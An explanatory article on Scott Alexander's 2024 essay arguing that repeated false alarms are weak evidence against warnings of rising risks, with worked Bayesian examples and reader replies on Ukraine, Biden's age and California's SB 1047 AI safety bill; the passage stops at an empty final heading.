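# Scott Alexander's "Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" and the replies to it

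## The 2024 post and the reasoning it attacks

The generalized anti-caution argument is the American blogger Scott Alexander's name for the common argument that a warning deserves no attention because people have warned about the same thing before and nothing happened. He attacked it in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a short essay on his newsletter Astral Codex Ten. The essay uses examples from Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, President Joe Biden's age and the safety of artificial intelligence. Readers disputed it at length in the comments.

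A critic's post, *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), gives Alexander's full name as Scott Alexander Siskind and his earlier blog as Slate Star Codex. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2024) lists the essay between weekly open threads 356 and 357. Counting forward from the week of the American election, that puts it on some day between 18 and 25 November 2024. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) released a reading of it on 5 December.

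The essay's main example is a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor grants that 100 mg was safe but advises against going higher. The patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, each time against the same advice and without harm. The patient decides that the doctor has been wrong three times and must be a fraud, then takes 1,000 mg and dies.

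The patient mistook each warning for a forecast that the dose would kill, but the doctor had said only that it might. Alexander's lesson is that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not become a failed prediction when the thing doesn't happen now. The doctor learned from each harmless dose that it was safe, and said so, but did not learn that the next one would be safe.

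The threshold is the dose, level or date at which the feared event happens, and in Alexander's cases nobody knows where it lies. A false alarm is a warning after which the event does not happen at the dose, level or date in question. A false alarm can still be sound advice, as the doctor's three warnings were. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100 percent. A base rate is how often an event happens in comparable cases, such as the share of 81-year-old men who develop dementia in a year. It is a sensible starting estimate before looking at the particular case.

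Alexander never numbers his premises, but the essay rests on these:

1. The feared event will happen at some threshold, or almost certainly will, and nobody knows where the threshold is.
2. The chance of the event grows with each step towards it.
3. Anyone who wants to warn in time has to start before the threshold, so a careful person's early warnings will mostly be false alarms.
4. Such a warning gives the event only a small chance of happening at this particular step, so a harmless step is what the warner mostly expected.

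If all of that holds, a run of false alarms is weak evidence against the next warning. But a patient could accept this conclusion and still reasonably take the 1,000 mg if the disease was going to kill them first.

### Weapons for Ukraine

The essay came out in a tense week. The United States had just allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, at targets inside Russia. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the decision "adds fuel to the fire", The War Zone reported. On 21 November Russia fired an experimental intermediate-range missile at the city of Dnipro. According to Task & Purpose, Russia notified Washington shortly beforehand through the channels the two countries keep for reducing nuclear risk.

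Some people feared that one more weapon would push Vladimir Putin into using a tactical nuclear bomb, or into a world war. Others replied that the West had already sent HIMARS rocket launchers, then ATACMS, then F-16 fighter jets, and no world war had followed, so the worriers were wrong and the West should escalate as far as it likes. Alexander objects to this reply and links to seven examples of it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that all seven are tweets, and quoted one whose point is instead that nuclear blackmail is a standing habit of Russian foreign policy.

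Alexander answers that some act, such as a nuclear strike on Moscow, would certainly start the war. The two sides therefore disagree only about where the threshold lies, which perhaps only Putin knows. He takes a warning about HIMARS to mean something like a 2 percent chance that this delivery crosses the threshold. On that reading, three deliveries without escalation should barely change anyone's mind. By his figures, a person who began with a 50 percent belief that Putin might escalate, rather than that he never would, should drop only to 48.5 percent.

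Alexander says he knows nothing about Ukraine, so he uses the 2 percent figure to illustrate a way of reasoning. His claim that "it's always reasonable to be cautious" when the line is unknown goes further than his premises support. Whether caution is reasonable depends on how much harm it does, and withholding weapons from Ukraine may do a great deal.

### Biden's age

In the Biden case, Alexander was describing his own mistake. Biden debated Donald Trump in June 2024 and did so badly that his party began to discuss replacing him. A few days later, in *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden*, Alexander admitted that he was among those who had failed to see it coming and explained how he had missed it.

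Republicans had been calling Biden senile for at least five years. They expected the 2020 debates to prove it, and when Biden did fine, they theorized that his aides had given him a secret drug for the evening. Alexander, who thinks a lot about drugs that sharpen the mind, was confident that no such drug exists. The same thing happened before press conferences and State of the Union addresses, while Democrats made similar claims about Trump. Alexander eventually "just tuned out this entire category of thing".

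In the November essay, he writes that he should have kept the base rate in mind. He puts the chance that an old man newly develops dementia at about 4 percent a year. If he had last thought about the question two years earlier, the chance that dementia had developed since then was about 8 percent, regardless of what Republicans were saying. The risk also rises steeply with age. *Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's ages and conditional probabilities* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the writer Paul Campos as saying that the share of people with dementia doubles every five years from age 65, which makes it eight times as common at 80 as at 65.

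Eight percent is not much. It would not have justified a belief that Biden had dementia, only a fresh look, and a fresh look was what Alexander had stopped taking. (The word "dementia" is his own inference from the debate and the news coverage. He cites no diagnosis.)

Alexander still has a low opinion of the accusers. He thinks the Republican political machine made the same charge at every election to see if it would stick. But he argues that the accusers' unreliability doesn't make the accusation false. In July he pointed out that twenty years of false rumors that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was on his deathbed "didn't make Castro immortal".

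In the July account, Alexander gives a second reason for his mistake, which the November essay leaves out. He had assumed that leading Democrats would know if Biden was failing, and that they could not be foolish enough to deny it and then schedule a debate that would expose him. The false alarms therefore explain only part of his mistake, since more care about base rates would not by itself have corrected his trust in the people closest to Biden.

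### California's AI bill

Alexander writes that the same thing is "obviously" going on with AI. The number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, used to train an AI model is a rough measure of its size. In his account, the mockers say that AI safety advocates feared models of 10^23 FLOPs and then models of 10^24, and that both turned out to be safe. Now the advocates fear models of 10^25, so the mockers conclude that they are oversensitive.

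In reply, he returns to the example of the doctor. He would be surprised if, in the year 2500, AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists carry out attacks. If AI will be able to do these things at some point, the disagreement is about when, and it makes sense to check whether it can do them now. He expects the first few checks to find nothing, but that would not make them foolish or justify skipping later ones.

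This time Alexander doesn't link to anyone who makes the argument. One commenter asked another which prediction of AI danger had failed, and the other had no example.

According to Alexander, the target of the mockery was SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. Earlier that autumn, he had told the bill's story from its supporters' side in *SB 1047*. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which aimed at "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

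Before training a model large enough to fall under the bill, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing the model. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk of that was unreasonable. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026, made developers report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and protected employees who reported dangers.

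Alexander mistakenly gives the bill's threshold as 10^25 FLOPs. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26, and only if the computing power for training cost over $100 million. The 10^26 figure was already in an earlier version analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) observed that it matched one in an executive order of President Biden's. The closest figure in the final text, 3 × 10^25, was a threshold only for fine-tuning, meaning further training of a model that the bill already covered.

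The slip doesn't affect his argument. If every figure in the sequence were ten times larger, the mockery and the answer to it would stay the same. If anything, the correct figure suits him better. He describes the threshold as "a little bigger than the biggest existing AIs", and the bill did target models "not yet known to exist", as quoted in the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In terms of the drug story, the bill called for tests at doses nobody had yet taken. It also required a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027 in light of new evidence, much as the doctor did after each harmless dose.

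The bill passed the legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Newsom's stated reasons did not include the generalized anti-caution argument, whatever weight it had in the wider debate. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as big ones, so a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Newsom signed a related bill by Wiener, SB 53, in 2025, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

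### Rising risk and constant risk

Alexander sees that his argument could be used to defend any crank, so he tests it on an invented one, Penny Panic. Before every election, she warns that if the Republicans win, they will cancel elections and rule as dictators. When they win and this doesn't happen, she repeats the warning before the next election. Alexander considers the objection that people can surely stop listening to her at some point.

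Alexander distinguishes the cases by how the risk behaves. Every drug becomes toxic at some dose (even water does), and the danger grows with the dose. Castro had to die eventually, and his death became more likely each year. Alexander puts Putin's response to provocation, Biden's dementia and the power of AI in the same class. But he sees no reason that the Republicans must eventually overthrow democracy, or that the chance rises with each election. In that case, he argues, one should assume a fixed chance per term, perhaps a tiny one, and change it only in response to new evidence. If Penny had persuaded someone to raise that estimate, her failed predictions are a reason to return to the original one. Trust in her should fall quickly if she said 98 percent and slowly if she said 2 percent.

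With Castro the place to go back to is the actuarial table, which gives the chance of dying at each age. A pundit who announces Castro's imminent death and gets it wrong has shown something about the pundit. The table stands, and next year's figure in it is higher. (Castro died in 2016, at 90.)

The distinction is less clean than Alexander makes it look, because the risks in his own worked examples do not rise. He gives every new weapon the same 2 percent risk and every year of old age the same 4 percent, presumably to keep the arithmetic easy. A constant risk, unless it is tiny, also adds up to near certainty over enough rounds, so rising risk cannot be the only difference between Penny and the doctor. Toxicology gives the doctor a reason to expect harm at some dose, regardless of the doctor's own record. Penny offers only her word, so after it has failed a few times there is no reason left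 to believe her.

Alexander advises readers to start by estimating how a danger rises over time. Someone who expects it to rise steeply can take each warning as a reminder of a risk that is small at any one moment but large in the long run. Without such an estimate, people can use "they said this years ago, and it didn't happen" to dismiss any warning about anything, which is why he calls the argument generalized. He thinks people have failed to make this estimate for Putin, AI and elderly politicians, and adds in brackets that Trump is 78.

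## How much a run of false alarms should change an estimate

Bayes's rule is the standard formula for updating, that is, for changing a credence in light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. For two rival theories, A and B, the rule is:

odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before it × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

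The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When the evidence is about equally likely under either theory, this ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

In his Ukraine example, Alexander compares an "Escalatory-Putin", who has a 2 percent chance of launching a tactical nuclear weapon after each new delivery, with a "Non-Escalatory-Putin", who has none. A delivery with no launch has a 98 percent chance under the first theory and a 100 percent chance under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98. After three such deliveries, the ratio is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.94, which turns even odds into 0.94 to 1 and gives Alexander's 48.5 percent for the escalatory theory. It takes about 34 deliveries with no launch to lower that probability to a third, and about 109 to lower it below 10 percent.

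A false alarm counts more against a forecaster who gave a higher probability. Suppose someone gives a 98 percent chance that the next delivery will bring a nuclear strike. If nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.02, and a listener who was 50 percent confident in that theory should drop to about 2 percent. It would take 194 quiet deliveries to lower confidence in the 2 percent theory by the same amount.

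Alexander's election figures also hold up. In his example, a reader thinks the chance of a Republican dictatorship is 0.00001 percent per term, while Penny Panic says it is 90 percent. The reader trusts Penny's judgment as much as their own, so they average the two estimates to get 45 percent. Three terms then pass without a dictatorship. The chance of that was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, on Penny's theory, but it was practically certain on the reader's own. The reader's credence in Penny's theory therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, and their estimate of the chance of a dictatorship next term falls to 90 percent of that, or 0.09 percent.

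In Alexander's second case, Penny and the reader both put the chance of a dictatorship next term at 2 percent, and a carefree friend puts it at 0.0001 percent. After three quiet terms, Alexander splits credence between the reader's theory and the friend's "49-51", which is the same calculation as in the Ukraine example, loosely rounded. This split isn't comparable with the earlier fall from 45 to 0.09 percent, which was in the chance of a dictatorship next term. In the second case, that chance falls from 1 percent to 0.97 percent.

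### When to stop expecting the event

In these examples, the listener starts out undecided, but Alexander's doctor is nearly certain that some dose will do harm. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Satya Benson asked what happens if the doctor is wrong. How many doses, and how large, must the patient survive before the doctor admits the drug is harmless?

One reply compared the theory that Castro is mortal, with the death rates in the actuarial table, with the theory that he is immortal, perhaps because he has found the Fountain of Youth. The immortality theory starts with a tiny credence. The mortality theory gives him a small chance of living to 100 or 110, so if he reaches 110, the credence in each theory should barely change. If he is still alive at 150, immortality may well be the more likely theory.

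The reply gave no numbers, but another commenter put the chance of death after 90 at roughly one in three each year. Suppose, for illustration, that when Castro is 90 the probability that he is immortal is one in a billion. A mortal man would have about one chance in 3,300 of getting from 90 to 110, so reaching 110 would raise the probability that he is immortal to only about one in 300,000. A mortal man's chance of getting from 90 to 150 would be about one in 37 billion, so reaching 150 would make the odds about 37 to 1 in favor of immortality. Someone else in the thread said that they would sooner conclude that Castro had lied about his birth date. That objection applies to all such calculations, because a long enough run of failed predictions may point to an explanation that nobody included.

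Another commenter offered a cleaner example. Someone is 99 percent sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. One quiet day should barely change their estimate, because a quiet first day was 99.9 percent likely even if the event was coming. Their estimate should still be 98 percent after 500 quiet days and 91 percent after 900, but it should fall to about 50 percent after 990.

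So Benson's question can be answered, but only by someone who has said in advance when they expect the event. No actuarial table exists for an untested drug. One commenter replied that the mathematics is the same, since one can choose a starting distribution for the dose that would kill half the people who took it and then update it. The same commenter conceded that for AI it is not even obvious whether to count in years, computing power or training data.

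The starting credence also matters a great deal. After 500 quiet days, a person who began at 99 percent is at 98, and a person who began at 50 percent is at 33. Choosing a starting credence can be hard, as Alexander shows in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. He notes that a hundred or so major inventions since agriculture have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a base rate near 0 percent for AI. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out each time, which suggests a base rate near 100 percent. Users of the forum LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis", and Bayes's rule doesn't determine which comparison to use.

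### Why the next dose can be more dangerous

The patient in Alexander's story cares more about whether the next dose is harmful than about whether the drug is harmful at some dose, and the probabilities of the two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a drug is given in ten doses of increasing size. The doctor is 90 percent sure that some dose will do harm, and thinks each is equally likely to be the first that does. Each dose then has a 9 percent chance of being the first harmful one, and there is a 10 percent chance that none does harm. The patient takes five doses safely. That rules out 45 of the original 100 percentage points and leaves 55, of which 45 belong to the remaining doses and 10 to the possibility that the drug is harmless. The probability that the drug will do any harm falls from 90 percent to 45/55, or about 82 percent. The probability that the next dose will do harm rises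 from 9 percent to 9/55, or about 16 percent.

The psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general case. Let *n* be the number of equally likely places, *L* the starting credence that the thing is in one of them, and *i* the number of places already searched without success. Then:

- chance that it is in any of the remaining places = (*n* − *i*)*L* / (*n* − *iL*)
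- chance that it is in the next place = *L* / (*n* − *iL*)

The main example is a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. As more drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls and the chance that it is in the next drawer rises, unless the starting chance that it is in the desk is 0 or 1. One student solved the problem by counting the 20 percent chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra places outside the desk, which makes ten equally likely places at the start. After seven empty drawers, three places remain and only one of them is in the desk, so both chances are one in three.

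Most people find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 university and high-school students two problems each, about the desk or about a late bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the next-step chance rises. Seven made the patient's mistake and thought that both fall. Nobody got all the numbers right in the versions that asked for them. In about two-thirds of the answers, students held one of the two chances fixed, as if it were a property of the desk, and one wrote that the probability was 80 percent, "and that's it!" When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the two extra places were locked drawers in the desk, a third of a new group solved it, but none of them could then solve the bus version.

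The chapter also has a case closer to Alexander's, from a story by Graham Greene. Dr Fischer invites six rich guests to pull six Christmas crackers. Five hold checks for two million Swiss francs, and he says that the sixth holds a bomb, though he may be bluffing. If the guests think a bluff is as likely as not, the first cracker has a 1 in 12 chance of exploding. After five have been pulled harmlessly, the guests have more reason to think that there is no bomb, but the last cracker has a 1 in 7 chance of exploding. The risk is higher because any bomb must be in that cracker.

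### The bus-stop objection

All of this depends on each dose being equally likely to be the first harmful one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that people forget the shape of the distribution, giving the example of a bus stop with no timetable. The average wait is ten minutes, and eight minutes have passed. Depending on the distribution, the expected remaining wait could now be shorter than it was at the start, the same, or longer.

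If waiting times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected remaining wait keeps shrinking, which the commenter compared to human lifespans. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the expected remaining wait never changes, as with a fluorescent tube that is as good as new until it fails. If they follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very late arrivals, the expected remaining wait grows after an initial stretch. The example was a type of adhesive hook: half fall off the wall within seconds, but one that has held for a few minutes will probably hold for a long time.

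The commenter wrongly claimed that, under a uniform distribution, the expected remaining wait always equals the time already waited. If the bus is equally likely to come at any moment in a 20-minute window, someone who has waited eight minutes should expect to wait six more. This error doesn't affect the commenter's main point. People who say that escalation has gone well so far and should speed up are treating Putin's threshold like the hook, while those who say that each step is riskier than the last are treating it like a lifespan. The commenter had never seen anyone try to work out which is right.

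The ten-dose case comes out very differently if the doses don't all have the same chance of being the first harmful one. Suppose that chance is 45 percent for the first dose and halves with each dose after it. The total over the ten doses is again about 90 percent. The table compares this with the equal-chance case, in percent.

| Safe doses so far | Equal chances: any harm to come | Equal chances: next dose | Halving chances: any harm to come | Halving chances: next dose |
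|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 90 | 45 |
| 1 | 89 | 10 | 82 | 41 |
| 2 | 88 | 11 | 69 | 35 |
| 5 | 82 | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| 9 | 47 | 47 | 1 | 1 |

Two doctors who both start out thinking the drug is 90 percent likely to be dangerous can reach very different estimates after nine safe doses. If one doctor's estimate has fallen far enough, that doctor should let the patient carry on, and the patient's reasoning, which looked foolish in Alexander's story, would be sound.

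Real beliefs may combine several probability distributions. One commenter gave Putin a 40 percent chance of having missiles too rusty to fly, a 20 percent chance of using them only if someone bombed Moscow, and a 20 percent chance of meaning his threats, then spread the last 20 percent evenly over 200 provocations. The commenter counted 136 threats so far and put the risk from the next provocation at 0.1 percent. The correct figure is 0.15 percent, because the provocations that passed quietly have ruled out a third of the original probability. On these numbers, the first provocation carried a risk of about 20 percent, since Putin might have meant what he said. After it passed quietly, the risk fell to about an eighth of a percent, and it rose very slightly with each later false alarm.

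Alexander's example weighs a theory that weapons deliveries carry no risk against a theory that each one carries the same 2 percent risk. Each delivery that passes without incident makes the no-risk theory slightly more likely, so the overall risk estimate for the next delivery can only fall, from 1 percent at the start to 0.97 percent after three. By his own arithmetic, people who mock the warnings are right that the estimate should fall and wrong only about how much.

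The example is easy to fix if we assume that, under the escalatory theory, the risk is 2 percent for the first delivery and doubles each time. After three safe deliveries, the probability of that theory falls to 46 percent, but the fourth delivery carries a 16 percent risk if the theory is true, so the overall risk has risen from 1 percent to about 7 percent. A commenter made this point without the figures, saying that three safe deliveries make it slightly more likely that Putin is non-escalatory but also make the next delivery more dangerous.

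Another commenter called the flat 2 percent "a bad model" for a different reason. If every delivery counts the same, then giving Ukraine thermonuclear warheads adds only 2 percent. This commenter thought the weapons were a distraction from how the war is going. They argued that the threat of nuclear use was real in October 2022 more because the Russian front near Kharkiv had collapsed than because of HIMARS. If that is right, three deliveries that leave the front where it was don't bring Putin three steps closer to the threshold, and neither side of the argument could infer much from them about what he would do if he were losing.

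### The perennial recession forecaster

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that some forecasters deserve no attention even though the event they warn of is certain to happen eventually. The commenter's example was Peter Schiff, whose name stood for a kind of economist who predicts a recession or runaway inflation every year. There will be another recession, so the commenter thought Alexander's argument would wrongly prevent anyone from dismissing these forecasters.

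The commenter withdrew the objection after replies pointed out that Alexander's cases need a risk that grows. It is unclear whether the risk of recession grows. One reply said a recession becomes less likely the longer a country goes without one. An economist in the thread leaned toward the opposite view, comparing the economy to a drunk staggering down a hallway, who is due to hit the wall if he hasn't for a while, but said it would be far more useful to know how fast he is moving and what is lying on the floor.

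A forecaster who warns of a recession every year can be dismissed whichever side is right. Suppose recessions start in 15 percent of years. This forecaster warns whether or not one is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a recession after the warning is still 15 percent. For the same reason, a correct warning from this forecaster is no evidence of skill. A forecaster who warns before 80 percent of recessions and in only 20 percent of other years would raise the chance to 41 percent.

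Alexander's doctor also warns before every dose, so the fourth warning gives no new information about the fourth dose. A patient would be right to learn nothing from it. The patient's mistake was to conclude that the dose was safe. Alexander more or less accepts this, since he treats such warnings as reminders.

### What caution costs

Deciding what to do requires comparing harms as well as estimating risk. In Alexander's example, the next weapons delivery carries about a 1 percent risk of a nuclear strike. Withholding the weapon makes sense only if a strike would do more than a hundred times as much harm as withholding it.

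A nuclear strike could easily be that bad. But several commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued that holding back also carries nuclear risks. If threats work, Russia has a reason to make more of them, other nuclear powers may copy it, and countries without nuclear weapons will want some. If withholding a delivery avoids a 1 percent risk now but adds half a percent later, caution reduces the risk by half as much as it seemed to. If it adds more than 1 percent later, it makes a nuclear strike more likely. Others thought this later risk was exaggerated. One argued that three years of war had left Russia unable to march across Europe, so escalation was now the greater danger. These commenters could all accept the 1 percent estimate and still disagree about whether to send the weapons.

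Commenters made a similar argument about AI. One accepted that AI will probably outcompete unaided humans at some point, but argued that if America slows down, the work will continue in China or inside governments, and people will keep dying of diseases that AI might have helped cure. Another complained that Alexander treats safety as having no downside. A doctor who forbids doses over 100 mg when the lethal dose is 1,000 mg denies the patient any benefit from the doses in between.

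Alexander answers that a small risk adds up. Over 20 deliveries, his even split between the two theories gives a 17 percent chance of a nuclear strike, which sounds far worse than 1 percent. But the benefits lost through caution add up too, since it means withholding 20 deliveries instead of one. If each delivery is worth the same and carries the same risk, the balance of risk and benefit is much the same as for a single delivery. The accumulated risk favors caution only if the risk rises from one delivery to the next faster than the benefit does.

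The cost of the precaution matters as well. One commenter thought the doctor had the strongest case of Alexander's examples, because some basic safety data on a new drug would be easy and cheap to get. Alexander also mostly defends testing for AI, which costs far less than halting development. A 1 percent chance that the next model is dangerous could justify months of tests even if it did not justify a ban.

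## Whether the danger has to arrive, and whether AI fits the pattern

Alexander trusts the doctor more than Penny Panic because he thinks the event the doctor fears will eventually happen. But the cases he groups with the doctor's are not equally certain. Putin "has to respond" to some level of provocation, though Alexander doesn't say the response has to be nuclear. Biden is only "likely" to get dementia, and Alexander concedes that some people live past 100 without it. AI "has to be powerful" at some level of technology, but that doesn't mean it has to be dangerous.

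### Assuming what is in dispute

Several commenters objected that Alexander had assumed his conclusion. People who doubt that AI will take over the world, or that arming Ukraine will start a world war, doubt that the event is coming, so telling them that false alarms count for little because the event is inevitable won't persuade them.

One commenter applied the same argument to predictions that AI will stop improving. Physics limits how powerful an AI can be, so the improvement must end at some point. A pundit who announces every year that AI has hit its limit could therefore use the doctor's defense and say that each better model only shows the limit had not yet been reached. Someone else gave the example of a physicist trying to accelerate a proton to the speed of light. Each bigger accelerator gets closer and none will ever reach it, but a person who saw only the steady approach might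 expect the next machine to succeed.

The best reply is that Alexander's argument doesn't require harm to be inevitable. If a doctor thinks it only 50 percent likely that any of the ten equally risky doses will do harm, the risk from the next dose still rises from 5 percent to about 7 after five safe ones. For a doctor who starts at 10 percent, it rises from 1 percent to just over 1. The second doctor has much less to worry about, and five safe doses are only weak evidence about which doctor started from the right figure.

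The case for caution has to come from evidence about the particular danger. A commenter pointed out that anyone can write a warning in Alexander's form about a Mexican invasion of the United States. It would be reasonable to reject that warning because of what we know about Mexico.

### Thresholds that nobody reaches

A threshold can exist and still be irrelevant. If the pills are really salt and sugar, one commenter argued, the lethal dose is far beyond what a patient could swallow, even at one 50 mg pill per second for 16 hours a day. (The figures are unlucky, since that comes to 2.9 kg a day and much less salt would kill anyone. The point holds for a patient who takes pills at a normal rate.)

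To prove that Putin has a threshold, Alexander uses the example of a nuclear strike on Moscow, which nobody is planning. The dispute was about the weapons the West might really send, and the great powers have fought many proxy wars since 1945 without a nuclear exchange. One commenter added that enough Western aid to Ukraine would convince Putin that continuing the war was more dangerous than ending it, and that he would reach this point well before he considered nuclear weapons. Stopping early lowers the risk in the same way when a doctor is 90 percent sure that one of ten doses will do harm. If the patient means to stop after the third dose, the doctor should see only a 27 percent risk.

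A related objection is that the danger of Russian escalation depends more on how badly Russia is losing than on the type of weapon used against it. If a Ukrainian armored division were about to drive into Moscow, Putin would hardly hold back because its tanks were Ukrainian. If Russian troops had marched into Kyiv under fire from ATACMS, he would have no reason to bomb Warsaw in revenge.

The reply is that the threshold may be much lower than a strike on Moscow. A humiliating conventional defeat might not threaten Russia's existence, but it might lead to a coup, which could kill Putin just as a strike could. That makes the threshold reachable, but it doesn't show that any given delivery brings it closer.

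AI developers keep using more compute to train their models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOPs, the level Alexander mentioned. The count is undated and leaves out undisclosed models, so the true number is higher. The first model above 10^26 FLOPs, the threshold actually in SB 1047, was xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI dates to February 2025, about three months after Alexander's essay. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOPs by the end of 2028.

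None of these models is known to have caused a disaster on the scale that SB 1047 described, so people who mock the warnings can count two more model sizes as false alarms. But 33 models of roughly one size are good evidence about that size and weaker evidence about the next size up, just as 33 patients surviving a dose of a drug would be weaker evidence about a higher dose. Companies also release their models with safeguards, which partly explain the lack of disasters after release.

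### Oil, population and limits that move

Commenters used peak oil, the point after which world oil production declines, on both sides of the argument. One offered it as another example of the mistake Alexander describes. People laugh at forecasters who expected the peak in 2000, the commenter argued, but the earth's oil is finite and will run out if people keep burning it. The commenter made the same argument about overpopulation. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists and business leaders, warned of famine some fifty years ago, and the world now feeds eight billion people, but there must be some limit to the calories an acre can produce.

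Others drew the opposite lesson. The limits were real, but the forecasters still went badly wrong because the limits moved: fracking added new supplies of oil, and synthetic fertilizer raised harvests. A country that finds as much oil as it burns is no closer to running out. The equivalent in the drug story would be a patient who builds up a tolerance between doses, so that 1,000 mg on Friday is no more dangerous than 100 mg was on Monday.

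One commenter thought the peak-oil camp had confused two meanings of "finite", taking the fact that the amount of oil is limited as evidence that it was about to run out. A problem can also stop mattering before anyone has to solve it. New Yorkers once worried about how to dispose of a growing amount of horse manure, until cars replaced the horses.

Commenters suggested that something similar could happen to AI risk if investors abandoned AI for some other invention or a war wrecked the world's chip factories. Either event would delay dangerous AI without making it impossible, but a long enough delay matters because a danger that is centuries away justifies much less caution now. The estimate of rising risk that Alexander recommends therefore needs to include dates and allow for people adapting.

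### Missing warning signs

One commenter argued that people who say "you were wrong last time" mean that they expect to see smaller troubles first. They would expect Castro to become frail before he died, Putin to escalate in some non-nuclear way before he used a nuclear weapon, and AI to do minor damage before major damage. If so, people who dismiss a warning may be relying less on the earlier false alarms than on the lack of such signs.

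Another commenter applied this to the drug. If it harms the liver and blood tests can detect the harm early, the doctor can raise the dose by 10 mg at a time and stop at the first bad result. A clean test is more reassuring the more often the test catches harm in advance. In the ten-dose example, the sixth dose carries a 16 percent risk after five safe ones. If a blood test never flags a harmless dose and catches 80 percent of harmful ones in advance, a clean result cuts the risk to about 4 percent. If it catches only 10 percent, the risk is still about 15 percent.

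Alexander's Castro example needs the same correction. He advises readers to stick to the actuarial table as long as Castro seems to be in about average health for his age. But many old people who die in a given year were already ill when it began, so an old man with no sign of illness has a lower risk than the table gives.

Some dangers give no useful warning. A Russian spy on a company's staff behaves like everyone else until the betrayal. A commenter similarly argued that nobody should have expected the attacks of 11 September 2001 to start with small planes hitting small buildings. Critics answered that al-Qaeda had attacked the World Trade Center before. One of them conceded the point after being told that the earlier attack hadn't enabled anyone to prevent the later one.

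Survival is also hard to learn from, because nobody would be left to record an extinction, so every living observer sees a record without one. One commenter concluded that people should learn little from the fact that AI has not killed everyone, and should study lesser harms instead. Another replied with a link to an essay against this reasoning.

People also explain away warning signs. By November 2024, Russia had brought in North Korean troops and fired its experimental missile at Dnipro, and commenters disagreed about whether this was the non-nuclear escalation that should worry them. One commenter thought that Putin would have to harm his own interests for a sign to be real, as he would by resuming nuclear tests, and that he hadn't done so by firing the missile.

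Putin gains from bluffing. He draws the red lines, decides what to do when someone crosses them, and benefits whenever the West stops short. Commenters reasonably concluded that his threats are poor evidence of what he will do. The threats offer little reassurance either, since he has good reason to hide his real threshold.

Several commenters said the signs of Biden's decline had been visible for years. Republicans and Democrats saw the same stumbles but disagreed about whether they came from dementia or from a stutter or an old habit, and some of the video clips did look less bad in context. These commenters thought Alexander's mistake was ignoring the evidence more than forecasting badly. That is a fair criticism of how he tells the story, though the fresh look he recommends would have turned up the same evidence. Another commenter thought Alexander had misread his source on dementia and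 that the yearly risk at 80 is about 7 percent rather than 4, which would raise his two-year figure from 8 percent to about 14.

### Claims that no single year can refute

One commenter asked Alexander what he would accept as proof that he was wrong about AI, and called a belief that nothing could disprove faith rather than science. The commenter also compared such warnings to stock tips, saying that a tip that a share will rise is worth a lot of money if it names the day and nothing if it doesn't. Alexander's own date for AI, 2500, is too late for any of his readers to check.

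A defender of the essay agreed that a vague claim deserves less credit because it fits many possible futures. But he or she argued that someone who has already discounted the claim for vagueness can't also count each year without disaster as a refutation. Similarly, three heads in a row don't disprove the claim that a coin is fair. The critic replied that three heads are still some evidence that the coin is weighted. Both are right, and they disagree only about how much to update.

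Another commenter said that a year without superhuman AI proves little, 50 years would prove more, and 1,000 would probably settle the matter. Since no one lives that long, the commenter suggested tracking the rate of AI progress and watching for early accidents.

The critics have the stronger argument about usefulness. A warning without a date is hard to refute, but a legislature can't use it to decide when to act. SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by calling for tests, which provide some information about each model without anyone having to predict which one will be dangerous.

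### Two claims about dangerous AI

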